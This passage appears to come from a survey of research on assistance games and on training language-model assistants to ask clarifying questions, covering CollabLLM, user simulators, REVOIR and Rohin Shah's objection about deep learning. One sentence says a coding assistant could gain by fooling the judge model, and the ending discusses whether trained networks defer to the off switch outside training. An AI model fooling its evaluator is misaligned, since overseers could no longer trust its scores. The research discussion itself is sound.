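*CollabLLM* (2025) extends training for collaboration to tasks such as writing a document. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues group it with methods that train a model to ask questions by rewarding the quality of its later replies, and note that such methods usually assume a fixed penalty for taking the user's time. In the *CollabLLM* evaluation, people working with a writing assistant periodically rated their last three exchanges from 1 to 10, and the instructions for a good score mentioned follow-up questions that move the document forward. Rewarding later replies gives a model a reason to gather information, as an assistance game does, but it doesn't require the model to represent what it is uncertain about.

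Laidlaw and colleagues propose going further by training a language model in an assistance game, though they have not yet tested this. The players' actions would be messages. A second language model would play the user, and θ would be a written description of a task that only this simulated user can see. A third model would judge at the end whether the task was complete. For a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests, including some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to find bugs that the user hadn't noticed. It would gain nothing by convincing the user that faulty code worked, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

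Much of the work in 2026 concerns the simulated users that such training depends on. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the dominant method as prompting a language model to play a user with a given intention, often telling it not to be too detailed. It also considers simulators, meant to be progressively more realistic, that start from a real user's first message or receive a description of the user's personality.

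*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant in simulation by withholding varying amounts of a complete task specification and varying how many exchanges the assistant is allowed. An assistant with one question left has to choose it more carefully than one with five, so the training includes the trade-off between questions that value of information is meant to capture. The evaluation uses real people and measures both the quality of the result and the burden on the user.

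More realistic training does not always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested whether training with uncommunicative users makes agents better at serving them. It kept the tasks the same but removed information from the simulated user's messages before they reached the agent. No training schedule that included these less informative users produced an agent that served them better than an agent trained with the original, more informative user. One possible reason is that the missing information affected the reward. If an agent is penalised for not knowing something it had no way to find out, it learns little from the penalty. The PPO assistant had a similar problem when it learned to stop building because of unlucky guesses.

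A model that asks good questions must also be able to use the answers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. If a model answers correctly 50% of the time without asking and 60% of the time after asking, a question adds only a tenth of a correct answer on average, even if it removes all doubt about what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by having the same separate model give the final answers for every system that could ask questions, so differences in score reflected only the questions.

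### Calculating the value of a question at the time

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR, the system from the section on choosing questions, needs no extra training. During the conversation, it calculates whether asking a question is worth more than acting immediately. In their question-answering test, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The model also proposes five questions for REVOIR to compare.

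REVOIR is the closest of these language-model systems to an assistance game, because it has an explicit belief, a human model and a calculation that includes future feedback. In the simulated kitchen, it satisfied about half of users' preferences even without examples of other users. It nearly matched an agent that always asked, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. But it looks only one question or correction ahead, and its five hypotheses may all miss what the user wants. If they do, REVOIR has the same problem as a robot whose model leaves out the feature Alice cares about.

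The same experiments suggest that a capable language model doesn't make this calculation by default. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models and concluded that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. The experiments mostly used small models and simulated users, so larger models or real conversations might give different results.

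### What training does not determine

Rohin Shah considers assistance games a very good framework but doubts that they can solve the safety problem if developers build highly capable AI by scaling up deep learning. He would be more enthusiastic if such systems came from explicit planning or search algorithms, because designers could then write uncertainty about what humans want into the algorithm.

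Deep learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that performs well on the training objective, and the program it finds is the intelligent system. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by observing them. But developers don't write the program. They can only constrain what it does on the training inputs, and many programs behave identically on those inputs, only some of which reason like the helper in an assistance game. Shah adds that anyone who tries to fix this will rediscover many of the problems that other alignment researchers already work on.

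Suppose engineers train Alice's robot in thousands of simulated homes, and it learns to ask before it throws out a box of papers. It might be weighing the value of her veto against the bother of interrupting her, or it might just have learned to ask whenever it sees a box. Either kind of robot would pass every test that involves boxes. But if Alice's old letters were in a carrier bag, a robot that had only learned to ask about boxes would throw them away, whereas one that weighed her veto would ask first.

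This objection seems to apply to the AssistanceZero assistant too, even though its designers wrote the tree search themselves and can inspect its predictions of the house. Once trained, the assistant performed equally well with the search switched off. Without the search, it is a network trained to recommend what the search would have chosen, and nothing guarantees that it would make the same choices as the search in a very different game. Even with the search on, the predictions come from the network, so if a prediction of the house is confident but wrong, the assistant will keep building the wrong house.

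REVOIR partly addresses the objection because its designers specified how it compares asking with acting, and it uses the same procedure for every request. Language models still supply the hypotheses, simulated answers and estimated rewards, so the procedure is only as reliable as they are. With explicit planning, Shah's problem applies to the components that supply the system's beliefs rather than to the whole system. That may make the problem easier to study, since engineers can read the hypotheses and check whether the right one is among them.

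Shah still finds assistance games useful for analysing how a large neural network should behave once deployed. He thinks their implications for training are less clear, since humans are unlikely to be involved for most of the data.

On this view, developers can use the theory as a standard for the finished system's behaviour. They can test whether the system asks a question when the answer would change its plan, keeps options open while it waits, and accepts a correction from someone who knows more than it does. Training on simulated later turns can make this behaviour more common, whether or not the network reasons about θ internally.

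The results about safety depend more on how the system reasons internally. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that defers because it is uncertain. If a network has only learned to leave switches alone in training, the theorem does not predict what it will do in situations unlike those it was trained on. Systems trained by RLHF have the same problem, since training a network to score well on a reward model doesn't guarantee that it will pursue a high score outside training. Shah's objection therefore doesn't favour two-stage reward learning, but it does mean that the mathematics of either approach is not enough to show that a trained network is safe.
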